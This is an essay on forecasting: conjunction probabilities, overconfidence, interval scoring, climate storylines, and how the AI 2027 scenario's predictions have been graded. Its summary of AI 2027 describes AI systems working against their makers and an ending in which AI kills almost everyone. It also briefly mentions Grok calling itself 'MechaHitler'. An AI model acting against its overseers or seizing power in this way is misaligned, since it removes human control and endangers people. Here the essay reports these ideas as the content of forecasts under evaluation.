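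Details are seldom independent, though. Suppose a forecaster makes five claims about a country's economy in 2035, and all five depend on whether a financial crisis strikes first. The chance of a crisis is 20 percent. Each claim has a 95 percent chance of coming true without a crisis and a 20 percent chance with one. That works out at 80 percent for each claim, as before:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%

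But the chance that all five come true is now

0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.2⁵ = 62%

which is almost twice the 33 percent for independent claims. With ten such claims it is 48 percent instead of 11. The drawback is that the claims also tend to fail together. If the crisis comes, only one of the five will come true on average.

Details can also conflict with each other. If five claims each fail in 20 percent of possible futures, and no two fail in the same future, then one of them fails in every future and the five can never all be true. When five claims are each 80 percent likely, the chance that all five are true can be anything from zero to 80 percent.

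The general formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A is true)

To use it, the forecaster puts the details in order and asks how likely each one is if all the earlier ones have come true. This is more work than multiplying 80 percents, but it makes her think about what connects the details.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

Connections between details can make them more likely to occur together, but can also mislead people about how likely the whole story is. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.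 Both groups chose among nine categories, ranging from "less than 0.01 percent" to "50 percent or more".

The second event can't be more likely than the first, but the forecasters put it more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman found the same kind of error for a second pair of events, and in a separate study of 245 students. The percentages are geometric means:

| Who | Broad event | Estimate | Detailed event | Estimate |
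|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman think a plausible cause misleads people because it is easier to judge how likely the effect is if the cause happens than how likely both are to happen. The forecasters may have started from the fairly high probability that an invasion of Poland would lead to a break in relations, and not lowered it enough for the small chance of an invasion.

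Another of their experiments supports this. They told 115 students that a health survey had included a Mr. F., and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58 percent chose it. When the second answer instead said that a different man, Mr. G., was over 55, so that the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, 29 percent chose it.

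Each group in Istanbul saw only one statement, as *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, so the result can't have come from people who saw "suspension" next to "invasion and suspension" and took the first to mean "suspension without an invasion". But this also means that no single forecaster contradicted himself. The heart attack experiment avoids that weakness, since each student saw both statements.

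The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects more broadly that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies, such as "how many men out of 100", instead of probabilities (*Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). If he is right, the error can be partly corrected, but readers of a scenario would benefit only if somebody restated it in frequencies. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people sometimes rate statements by how good they are as guesses, in which case it is reasonable to prefer an informative one. This explanation fits ranking tasks, but it fits the Istanbul experiment less well because those forecasters had to give a percentage.

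A forecaster can guard against the error by giving odds for the broad outcome before writing the story. For the break in relations, she would list other possible causes, such as a spy scandal or a clash at sea, and give each a share of the total probability. If the invasion story then seems likelier than the total, she has made a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman warn that relying on stories makes outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem likelier than equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing.

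### Narrow and wrong, or wide and right

Readers often prefer a precise answer even when they know it was wrong. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which people ranked estimates of uncertain quantities. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants compared two estimates, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and learned that the true number was 159. Only the wide estimate contained the truth, but 90 percent judged the narrow one better, according to *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997).

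In an earlier study, which Yaniv and Foster (1990) describe in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, participants imagined being a senator who had asked two aides for quick estimates. One aide estimated that federal spending on education in 1987 was $20 to $40 billion, and the other said $18 to $20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion. Participants then chose which aide they would rather consult in future.

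Yaniv and Foster explain such choices with a model in which people dislike an estimate for two reasons, which add up:

|t − m| / g + a × ln(g)

Here t is the true value, m is the middle of the range and g is its width. The first term is the error relative to the precision the estimator claimed. The second term grows with the width and is weighted by a, which is how much the reader minds a wide range. For the UN question, the narrow estimate scores 1.4 + 2.3a and the wide one scores 0.06 + 5.5a, so a reader prefers the narrow one if a is above about 0.42.

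The 90 percent who preferred the narrow range had sensible reasons. Its middle was 145, which is 14 away from the truth, while the middle of the wide range was 175, which is 16 away, so anyone who needed a single number was slightly better off with the narrow estimate. A person who answers "50 to 300" also seems to know very little about the UN. But readers of a forecast about 2050 can't check it against the truth, so they see only how precise it is.

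Estimators seem to respond to this taste. In the 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people 42 general-knowledge questions and had them give ranges they were 95 percent sure contained the answers. The ranges contained the answer only 43 percent of the time, and the typical person would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to be right 95 percent of the time. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that people's 90 percent ranges typically contain the truth about half the time. Expertise doesn't guarantee better ranges, since business managers who gave 90 percent ranges for their own industries were right between 38 and 58 percent of the time.

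These ranges were still informative, because people gave wider ones when their errors were larger. An untrained person's range is therefore a reasonable rough guide to the size of the likely error, but it is unwise to treat its ends as limits. People who know little about a subject are especially likely to give a precise answer that they don't trust, and *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) found that allowing them to answer "don't know" let them avoid this.

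Yaniv and Foster point out that people reward a forecaster for precision as soon as they hear the forecast, but for accuracy only once the answer is known. The delay hardly matters for a forecast about next week, but a forecaster who makes a precise prediction about 2050 may get credit for that precision for 24 years before anyone finds out whether it was justified.

### A score for ranges

Counting how many ranges contain the truth doesn't solve this problem. A forecaster could be right 90 percent of the time by answering "between zero and a trillion" to nine questions out of ten and giving a far too narrow range for the tenth. Yaniv and Foster's students noticed much the same trick.

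The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) gives the formula, in which α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the range:

score = width + (2/α) × miss

The miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range, or zero if the range contains the outcome. Lower scores are better. For a 90 percent range, α is 0.1, so the score is the width plus 20 times the miss. Here are three ranges and four possible outcomes:

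| 90 percent range | Outcome 5 | Outcome 6.5 | Outcome 7 | Outcome 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 to 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 12 | 22 | 62 |

The range from 0 to 10 scores 10 whenever it contains the outcome. The range from 4 to 6 scores 2 on a hit and 22 if it misses by one unit. Suppose the outcome is certain to fall between 0 and 10. The narrow range then has the better average only if

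2 + 20 × (expected miss) < 10

so its expected miss, counting each hit as zero, has to be under 0.4 units. It can afford to miss by one unit up to 40 percent of the time, or by two units up to 20 percent of the time.

A third range may be better than both. Suppose the outcome has a 70 percent chance of falling between 4 and 6, a 15 percent chance of being exactly 3, and a 15 percent chance of being exactly 7. The range from 4 to 6 has an expected miss of 0.3 and an average score of 8, which beats 10. But the range from 3 to 7 never misses and always scores 4.

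A forecaster can find the range with the lowest expected score by moving one end at a time. Raising the top by 0.1 always adds 0.1 to the score, but it subtracts 20 × 0.1 = 2 if the outcome is above the new top. Raising the top therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome above the range is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to lowering the bottom. The best range leaves a 5 percent chance on each side, as an honest 90 percent range should, so the interval score is a proper scoring rule.

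Applied to the UN question, the score gives a surprising result. If both estimates were 90 percent ranges, "140 to 150" scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 and "50 to 300" scores 250, so the narrow one wins, as most participants thought. If they were 95 percent ranges, the multiplier is 40, the narrow estimate scores 370 and the wide one wins. Which estimate was better depends on how sure the estimators claimed to be, and neither estimate included that. (One question is also far too few to rank two people.)

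Forecasters can combine the scores of several ranges, such as a 50 percent range for readers who want detail and a 90 percent range for those who need to be safe. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains how to do this for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. Its weighted interval score has separate penalties for wide ranges, forecasting too high and forecasting too low, so forecasters can see what kind of mistake they tend to make. *EpiFlow* (2026), which combines 11 ranges, calls this score the de facto standard for epidemic forecasts.

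The interval score has the same units as the quantity being forecast, so a score of 10 is excellent for world population in millions and terrible for global warming in degrees. As with the Brier score, the useful comparison is with a baseline's score on the same question.

### Why vagueness pays

Public forecasts are often vague. Even if audiences like precision, commentators can satisfy them by telling a detailed story while staying vague about its date and odds. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) called this a survival skill and said that leading pundits have mastered "the art of appearing to go out on a limb". They vividly describe a collapse or a backlash and say it "could" or "might" happen, words that people take to mean anything from a 10 percent to an 85 percent chance.

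Suppose two commentators both think a government has a 70 percent chance of falling within two years. One publishes that forecast and has a 30 percent chance of looking wrong. The other writes that the government "could soon collapse", which sounds at least as confident. She can claim to have predicted the collapse if it happens and point to the word "could" if it doesn't. As long as readers treat a failed 70 percent forecast as a blunder, the vague wording is better for a commentator's career.

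Tetlock's example is Thomas Friedman, the New York Times columnist, who warned in the 1990s that expanding NATO eastward could provoke a Russian nationalist backlash. The warning had no date and no odds, so nobody can score it or tell whether Friedman forecasts better than Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska whose forecasts on hundreds of questions over four years made him a superforecaster. Tetlock adds that skill at telling a good explanatory story is only weakly related to accuracy.

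A forcefully worded prediction can still be too vague to check. In *The Power of Precise Predictions*, Tetlock and Scoblic quote former US vice president Dick Cheney's prediction that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran "will lead to a nuclear-armed Iran". The prediction contains no hedge, but it can never be proved wrong because it has no date. They argue that people who make such predictions feel less accountable, which encourages overconfidence and more extreme predictions.

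Accountability changes how people think as well as how they write. In laboratory studies since the early 1980s, Tetlock found that people who expect others to check their accuracy are less overconfident and more willing to update their beliefs. He and the psychologist Jennifer Lerner think this is because people look for their own mistakes before someone else can find them. Forecasting tournaments create the same pressure with fixed questions, stated probabilities and neutral judges.

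Famous commentators, however, have little to gain from a tournament. When Tetlock's team invited some to take part, more than 90 percent declined. A few were willing if they could stay anonymous, and others replied that they didn't make predictions. The pressure to make checkable forecasts probably has to come from the people who pay for forecasts or publish them. An editor can refuse to print a prediction without a number and a date, and can publish each contributor's average score beside the score of a baseline. It helps if someone else chooses the questions, since forecasters who choose their own can stick to easy ones. Readers also have to stop treating a single failed 70 percent forecast as a blunder.

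These measures are weaker for long horizons, because a forecaster may have retired by the time a claim about 2050 can be checked. An editor can still ask for the odds and the resolution criteria at publication, which at least makes it obvious when a forecaster is being vague.

### Climate storylines

Climate scientists sometimes have to choose between a vague probability and a precise account with no probability. Theodore Shepherd, of the University of Reading, and colleagues have argued for the precise account, which they call a storyline, in some cases. A storyline is a physically consistent description of how a past event, or a plausible future one, would unfold under stated circumstances. Scientists who write storylines deliberately don't estimate how likely the whole story is.

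The argument for storylines is that scientists know some parts of climate change much better than others. They are confident that a warmer world makes heatwaves hotter and lets the air hold more moisture, but much less sure how warming will change the winds and storm paths. A single probability for "a heatwave of 45 °C in Paris" mixes the two, so uncertainty about the winds can hide what scientists know about the heat. Another reason, given in *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem* (2024), is that the weather behind an extreme event is rare by definition, so estimates of its probability are very uncertain.

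Modellers can rerun a real heatwave in a warmer or colder climate by forcing the winds in a climate model to follow what happened. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* (2026) describes this as a way to separate the direct effect of warming from changes in air circulation. For example, if the real heatwave peaked at 41 °C, and the same winds in a world 1.5 °C warmer produce a peak of 43.5 °C, a hospital can plan for 43.5 °C without knowing when such winds will return. *Conditional pathways-based climate attribution* (2024) says that storyline studies analyse the size of an effect, given the circulation, while other approaches usually analyse the probability of an event.

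Energy planners can use storylines too. *The Climatological Renewable Energy Deviation Index (CREDI)* (2023) proposes a measure of how far wind and solar generation depart from normal, and picks out four past years as storylines, including 1998, the most unusual year for solar power, and 2016, the most unusual for wind. An engineer can test whether a planned electricity grid would get through a repeat of 2016, and look for similar years in simulations of a warmer climate.

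The main weakness of a storyline is that the circumstances it takes for granted may themselves become more or less common. If C is the weather pattern and E is the extreme event, then

P(E and C) = P(C) × P(E if C occurs)

A storyline covers only the last term. Suppose a storm pattern occurs on 10 percent of winter days and brings extreme rain on 10 percent of those days, so the pattern causes extreme rain on 1 percent of all winter days. Suppose warming doubles the chance of extreme rain when the pattern occurs, but makes the pattern half as common. A storyline would correctly show that the risk in such a storm had doubled, although the share of winter days with extreme rain from this pattern would still be 1 percent.

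Even with the weather pattern fixed, temperatures can vary somewhat, depending for instance on how dry the soil is. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* reports that storyline studies rarely address this uncertainty, and that it is difficult to give a well-calibrated range for their simulations. The figure of 43.5 °C may therefore look more precise than it is.

Storylines also carry the risk that Tversky and Kahneman identified, which is that vivid causal detail tends to make people overestimate how likely a story is. Scientists who give no probability can't break the conjunction rule, but their readers will probably judge the story's likelihood anyway. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of judging probability.

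A storyline can still contain a checkable claim if it describes the circumstances precisely enough for others to recognise them. An example is "The next time a high-pressure system at least this strong sits over France for five days in July, the peak temperature in Paris will be between 42 and 45 °C, with 80 percent confidence." This claim is detailed and gives a probability, but it may be decades before the right weather occurs and anyone can check it. In the meantime, it is useful to a hospital that wants to know how the heat would affect its wards. An insurer setting a yearly premium also needs to know how often the weather pattern will occur.

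## Write a detailed scenario and show which parts are claims

A climate storyline follows a single event, such as a heatwave. A scenario may follow companies, governments and a technology for several years, and the writer has to make them fit together. Someone answering a list of separate questions might forecast that an AI company will spend $100 billion on data centres next year and, in a later answer, that its revenue will be $20 billion, without having to reconcile the two or even noticing the $80 billion gap. In a scenario, she would have to explain where the rest of the money came from.

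Every detail added to a scenario lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. But a story whose parts fit together seems more probable than it is, as Tversky and Kahneman found when they asked forecasters about an invasion of Poland. Readers can use a scenario as a forecast only if they know which sentences the writer is willing to be judged on.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried hard to make the scenario in *AI 2027* checkable, and two of them have since graded part of it. In their story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own research. China steals the company's best model in early 2027. During that year AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning it is much better than the best people at every mental task. The systems show signs of working against their makers, and a committee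 of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to safer methods, which work.

The team wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped that draft and wrote it again the same way. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They considered claims about the future "often frustratingly vague", so they tried to be concrete and give numbers, even though this meant depicting "one of many possible futures".

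In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, one of the writers, recalls that they wanted the second ending to give people more than two or three months to make AI safe. They couldn't write a realistic version because it needed geopolitical assumptions they found hard to believe. In the story, China is only a few months behind. If they had only answered separate questions about whether America will pause and whether China will catch up, they might not have noticed the conflict.

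Lifland says he and his coauthors tried to make the story as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On the main points, such as when AI would overtake people and whether it would share human goals, they tried to pick the most likely answer. On many smaller points, every specific answer was unlikely, but they still picked one. He recalls giving the AI's exact goals in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right.

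He also warns against always writing down whatever is most likely to happen next. Suppose a dramatic event such as a war has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who follows that rule will never include it, even though it has a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027. A story made entirely of typical months can therefore be unlikely as a whole. Lifland thinks his team probably included too few surprises, though he adds that critics can point to each one as improbable.

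Readers seem to find scenarios more convincing than arguments. Lifland says the subject "feels more pressing or real" in a story, which was one of the team's reasons for writing one. *Comments on “AI 2027”* accepts that concrete details attract attention and can be proved false, but argues that emphasizing uncertainty prevents overconfidence and encourages plans that work across many outcomes. It finds no good reason to present a single precise story that the writer doesn't think is all that likely. One reader replied on LessWrong that the working parts of a precise story can be reused in other hypothetical cases. That's true of the reasoning about China's lead, which matters whether superhuman AI comes in 2027 or 2035, but less true of the date.

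### The most likely year

The date in the title misled many people. In November 2025 the team added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is 50 percent likely to have happened.

The difference can be large when the event might take a very long time. Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability like this (the numbers are invented):

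| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 18% | 14% | 9% | 8% | 44% |

Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives it only an 18 percent chance, and her cumulative probability doesn't pass 50 percent until 2030.

When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The project, which Kokotajlo founded, complained that several newspapers had treated 2027 as a confident prediction and then compared it with his newer median. By January 2026 that median was December 2030, about two and a half years later than his old one, but comparing it with the year in the title made his forecast seem to have moved by more than three years.

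The newspapers' mistake was easy to make, because the team called the story their "best guess" on the first page. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, instead suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of the futures they expected. He said they kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". The team also hoped that including two endings would keep them from seeming too confident, but both endings have superhuman AI in 2027, so the second adds no doubt about the date.

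### Grading the numbers

Ten months after publication, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. For each one they estimated a pace of progress, where 100 percent means that the world moved as fast as the story and 50 percent means half as fast. Overall they put the pace at about 65 percent. Three of the measures show how much lies behind that figure:

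| Measure | Predicted | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Two different curves | One measured trend | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

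The SWE-Bench forecast was worse than it looks, because the best score was already 72 percent when the team made it. The team expected a gain of 13 points, but the score rose by 2.5, about a fifth as much. A prediction of no change would have been much closer.

The third measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of coding task, based on how long skilled people take, at which an AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. The scenario's writers had a model of how this length would grow, but the graph they published contained an error and rose faster than a central path from the model. AI is progressing at 1.04 times the pace of that path and 0.66 times the pace of the graph. The first figure is better evidence about the model, but the second is better for grading the forecast, since the graph is what readers saw at the time.

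The overall figure also depends on how you average. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned compute, the computing power that companies use to build and run AI. Averaging all 15 gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead grouped the predictions by category and averaged the categories, which gives between 58 and 66 percent. To see why the results differ, suppose the seven compute predictions are at 95 percent of the predicted pace, and the other eight, in four categories of two, are at 55 percent. The average of the 15 predictions is then 74 percent, but the average of the five categories is 63 percent.

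They had a good reason to prefer categories. They were fairly sure how much compute companies would have and much less sure what AI could do with it, so counting compute seven times would mostly give them credit for the easier forecast. They also chose the less flattering total. Still, someone who wanted a higher or lower total could get one from the same data by counting differently.

They used the 65 percent to move the story's dates. In the scenario, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence takes place during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the leap would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. (After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.)

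This calculation assumes that the story is right about everything except its speed. The predictions graded so far are mostly about trends in spending, revenue and test scores, which were already rising in 2025. The scenario is alarming because it claims that AI will then improve itself so fast that it far surpasses human abilities within a year. A forecaster who expected the same trends but no such leap would have earned similar grades.

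### How the verdict changed during 2026

In a note added to their grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo give a preliminary estimate of the pace as about 75 percent as of July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging.

Some of the rise from 65 to 75 to 70–90 probably reflects events catching up with the scenario, but the August figure also covers a different set of predictions. The team had dropped the old benchmark forecasts, including the poor SWE-Bench result, which would tend to raise the average. It had also dropped the late-2025 compute forecasts, which had mostly been on pace, and that would tend to lower it.

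The worst result in August was for public attention to AI, which the team had measured with an opinion survey. AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before, so they wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. A reader replied that he trusted the survey more than their impressions, since they mostly hear from people who care about AI. Someone else had suggested leaving the measure out, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That would be reasonable for estimating how fast AI is improving, but a grade of the scenario has to include the forecast because the team made it and it was wrong.

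A measure of pace doesn't apply to a political event that didn't happen. In the mid-2026 section of the story, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring compute. The team wrote in August that they would probably have heard by then if this had happened, and called the section more of a miss.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reversed the earlier verdict on speed. It used a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier,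 the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 percent.

Within nine months, the same team judged that the world was moving about a third slower than the story and, on another measure, that it was five months ahead. The team had good reason to look at the newer measure, because the plot depends on AI speeding up its own development. But that measure rests on METR's judgement of one company, given as a wide range, whereas anyone can look up a benchmark score.

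### What it is worth to grade your own prose

Lifland and Kokotajlo also reviewed the passages without numbers and concluded that most were on pace. Their comments are mostly like "this seems correct" or "fairly accurate". The scenario describes AI agents in 2025 as impressive but unreliable, and seldom used by ordinary people, which few would dispute.

They admit some errors. The story put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they now estimate that the leading American company is at most two months ahead. They also say that one long passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast.

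Other verdicts depend on how a reader interprets a word. The scenario says that companies "frequently" update their models, and Lifland and Kokotajlo counted this as correct because new releases had become more common. One reader commented that he had expected daily or weekly updates and would give the prediction a B or B minus. The scenario also says that AI would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user prompted them. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users' prompts and partly unprompted, and Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't decide whether that counts against the prediction.

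The claims that matter most to the plot are the hardest to settle. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that the post grades the numerical predictions rigorously, but nobody can grade a claim that a model shares its makers' goals until something goes badly wrong.

The self-grading shows little sign of leniency. In the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reader, had said that progress was only about a month behind the story and that reality had essentially matched every prediction for August by the end of September. That is far more generous than 65 percent. The weakness of the prose grades is that another grader could reach a different verdict from the same events, and no rule would settle who was right.

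### A list of questions for the same year

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that Lifland co-founded, shows an advantage of separate questions over a story. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the answers of 421 people who forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. They were not a typical group, since half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Many also gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer.

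| Question | Value known at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skill | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
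| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Because people gave ranges, Epoch AI could check their calibration, which would be impossible with a single predicted path. The ranges were about right for the benchmarks and too narrow for revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the true one was nearer $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many people expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold.

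The survey didn't require consistent answers, so respondents could forecast test scores almost perfectly and revenue at half its true value without explaining why such capable systems would sell so poorly. Writing the scenario required thinking about the link between capability and sales, and its revenue forecast for OpenAI was only 10 percent too low. This was one number for one company, so it isn't strong evidence that writing a scenario helps.

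People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later, so a year of results was little help in deciding whose long-range view to trust.

### Faster than most people expected

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The overestimates were small and came mostly from the heads of AI companies.

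Some of the misses were large. In August 2025, Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it had scored 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. Most forecasters expected the length of coding task that AI can do with 80 percent reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April.

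Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But for the overall pace he relies on the team's own estimate of 70 to 90 percent, so his ranking isn't an independent check of it. And when a whole field moves faster than expected, the fastest forecast will look good even if its reasoning was unsound. The comparison does show that a reader in 2025 who dismissed the scenario's first two years as hype and trusted the more cautious forecasts would have been further from the truth.

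### Shorter tasks in real work

In November, Naam (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used internal data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task their AI agents can complete in real research work. At 80 percent reliability, the task lengths in the original scenario are 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies.

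METR and the companies are measuring different things. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the answer. In a company, the instructions may be vague, the code may be millions of lines long, and only a colleague can tell whether the result is good. In one comparison, Naam extrapolates from benchmarks to a task length of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

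The figure of twelve minutes is low partly because 80 percent success is a strict standard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. At a standard of about 50 percent, the figure would therefore be in hours. Critics of Naam have also raised the problem of impossible tasks. If 15 percent of real requests would fail however short they were, an agent would have to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and agents are that reliable only on very short tasks.

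The size of the gap is also disputed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put task lengths inside AI companies at only two or three times shorter than METR's, with no clear sign that the gap was growing quickly. For software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it put the length at about 20 times METR's. Part of the disagreement may be because Naam used extrapolated lengths, while Redwood Research compared task lengths with those on METR's own tests.

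The forecast of METR's measure is roughly on course, and Naam's data don't refute it. They do weaken the next step in the story, where agents that do well on such tests take over the research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly warns that research has many possible bottlenecks, and that overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in agent use by OpenAI's staff. But agents that reliably finish only short tasks could speed up a company a good deal if people run thousands of them and check the results. So METR's estimate for Anthropic and Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google could both be right.

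### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post from August 2021 that described the next five years of AI more than a year before ChatGPT. In his 2025 introduction to AI 2027, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but also listed some errors. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He had predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted hadn't arrived.

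Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the same post as a success and list the chip restrictions among four predictions it got right. Alexander counts the restrictions as an error because they came more than a year earlier than predicted. Both judgments are fair, since the first grades the event and the second grades the date, but someone who read only one of the lists would get an impression of the prediction that depended on which list it was.

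The post was impressive. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that its predictions have held up well, and they link to a claim-by-claim evaluation from early 2025 on LessWrong that counts the correct, partly correct and incorrect ones. But the post was a story, not a list of claims with odds, so we can't tell from a count of hits whether it was well calibrated. There's also a selection problem, because many people speculated about AI in 2021 and we hear most about the one who turned out to be right.

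Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) looked much further ahead. Kahn was a nuclear strategist whom some call the father of scenario analysis, and the book made him the leading figure in professional futurism. Muehlhauser (2017) describes how Richard Albright later graded the book's list of 100 technical innovations "very likely" by 2000, leaving out its broader speculation. Eight experts rated each innovation from 1, for a remarkable prediction that came true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

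About 45 percent of the predictions passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication and the spread of business computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The judges agreed most on plain statements, such as "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers", and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90–95 per cent" of the 100 items on their list. That may not mean that they expected 90 to 95 percent of them to happen, but Muehlhauser noticed that just after the list, they gave 25 "less likely" possibilities odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or 17 to 83 percent. They must therefore have thought the first 100 were more than 83 percent likely. If they had given each a 90 percent chance, their average Brier score would be 0.45, much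 worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by saying 50 percent every time.

Even so, it's hard to tell how good the forecasts were, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items. If informed people at the time would have expected only 20 of them to happen, 45 is a good result.

| Scenario | What people graded | How far ahead | Who graded it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
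| *The Year 2000* | A list of 100 innovations | 33 years | Eight experts | About 45% accurate |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Its predictions, one by one | Under 4 years | A LessWrong post | Held up well, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| AI 2027 | 15 numbers, plus the prose | Under 1 year | Two of its writers | About 65% of the predicted pace |

The results can't be compared, since one is a share of correct items and another is a speed. The oldest of the three is easier to grade in one respect, because Kahn and Wiener put their claims in a numbered list with a date and at least a rough degree of confidence.

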